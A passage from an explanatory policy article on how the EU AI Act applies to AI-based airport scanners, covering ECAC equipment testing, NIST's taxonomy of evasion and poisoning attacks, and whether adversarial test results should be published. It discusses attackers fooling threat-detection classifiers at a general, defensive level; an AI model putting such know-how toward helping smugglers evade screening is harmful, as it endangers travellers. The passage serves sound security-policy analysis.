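| 27 July 2026 | Articles 102 to 110 | The Commission must consider the high-risk requirements when it adopts new equipment rules |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems | None for software that only looks for objects |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for products under Annex I | Article 15 binds Section A products, but not aviation security equipment |

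AI-based airport scanners in Europe will therefore not necessarily all comply with Article 15 in August 2028. The duty in Article 102 is already in force, but it applies to the Commission, not to manufacturers. Article 102 is also slightly broader than the parallel articles on trains, ships and cars, because it covers any AI system in aviation security equipment, not only those that are "safety components".

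Article 102 does not cover scanners outside aviation, such as a terahertz imager at a courthouse door. Article 15 would apply to such a scanner only if it qualified as high-risk under a different product law or through one of the uses listed in Annex III. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### European equipment tests and a shared vocabulary

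Europe already tests security equipment independently of the AI Act. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body with 44 member states, runs a Common Evaluation Process in which laboratories test products against shared performance standards. One category covers automated prohibited items detection systems (APIDS), software that searches X-ray images of cabin bags for items such as guns and knives. Another covers body scanners.

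ECAC restricts the detailed detection requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories test the software with inputs designed to mislead it. This process would be a natural place for Europe to introduce adversarial tests for airport scanners, because the laboratories already have the equipment, threat objects and clearance.

Anyone writing such a test would need to specify the attacker, and could use the terms in NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning. The report classifies attacks by the stage of machine learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Using an object to make a scanner miss a threat would be an evasion attack, which targets a trained model in use. Poisoning attacks happen earlier, when somebody tampers with the training data or with a model that developers build on. They matter here too, because synthetic training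 images may come from an outside supplier.

A rule written in the taxonomy's terms could require a test of evasion by an attacker who has no access to the model and gets ten attempts. That requirement would be much easier to enforce than a general reference to adversarial examples. The taxonomy is voluntary and sets no pass mark.

### Should the results be public?

Publishing detailed test results would help attackers. In the example with 20 conditions, publishing the detection rate for each one would raise a smuggler's chance from 5% to near certainty. Keeping the software secret also keeps attackers from getting the full knowledge that the strongest published attacks rely on. Most published attacks failed in tests on commercial cars, which suggests that this secrecy matters in practice. Ortyl notes that changes to detection models are subject to regulatory approval, so a published weakness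 could remain unfixed for some time.

The same secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests were sound. Tramèr could cast doubt on most of the detectors of adversarial examples only because their developers had published the results. A confidential evaluation can contain the same mistake, but far fewer people can notice it. Airports that buy scanners have to trust the manufacturer and the certifying authority, and academic researchers have to work with small public data sets that may not resemble data from the equipment in service.

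Secrecy is also hard to maintain for the lifetime of a scanner, because manufacturers, maintenance contractors and testing laboratories all need some access. A classifier that is safe only while its weaknesses stay secret becomes unsafe if one of these organizations leaks them.

Some arrangements fall between full publication and full secrecy. Anyone who obtains the N42.59 standard can read its test method, but the standard doesn't reveal how a particular scanner scored. Manufacturers and independent developers can request Cignal's synthetic images through its website. For the National Academies' *Airport Passenger Screening Using Millimeter Wave Machines* (2017), a committee of outside experts took its own measurements on scanners at US airports to check whether their emissions complied with guidelines. The committee did not assess how well the scanners detected threats, but a similar committee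 with security clearance could examine adversarial tests.

An authority could also publish the design of its adversarial tests while withholding the objects and conditions that succeeded. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to state what their attacker wants, knows and can do. For a scanner, the authority could add who carried out the attack, how many attempts they had and whether they tested the software version now in use. This would let outsiders judge how demanding the test was while giving smugglers little help. According to the ICAO paper's summary, US policy already encourages agencies to share information about their AI systems with outside groups.

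Publishing whether each product passed is riskier, because named results would show attackers which product is weakest. Publishing a single result for all of an authority's scanners would reduce this risk, but many authorities operate only one or two models, and anyone who has been through the checkpoint can see which ones.
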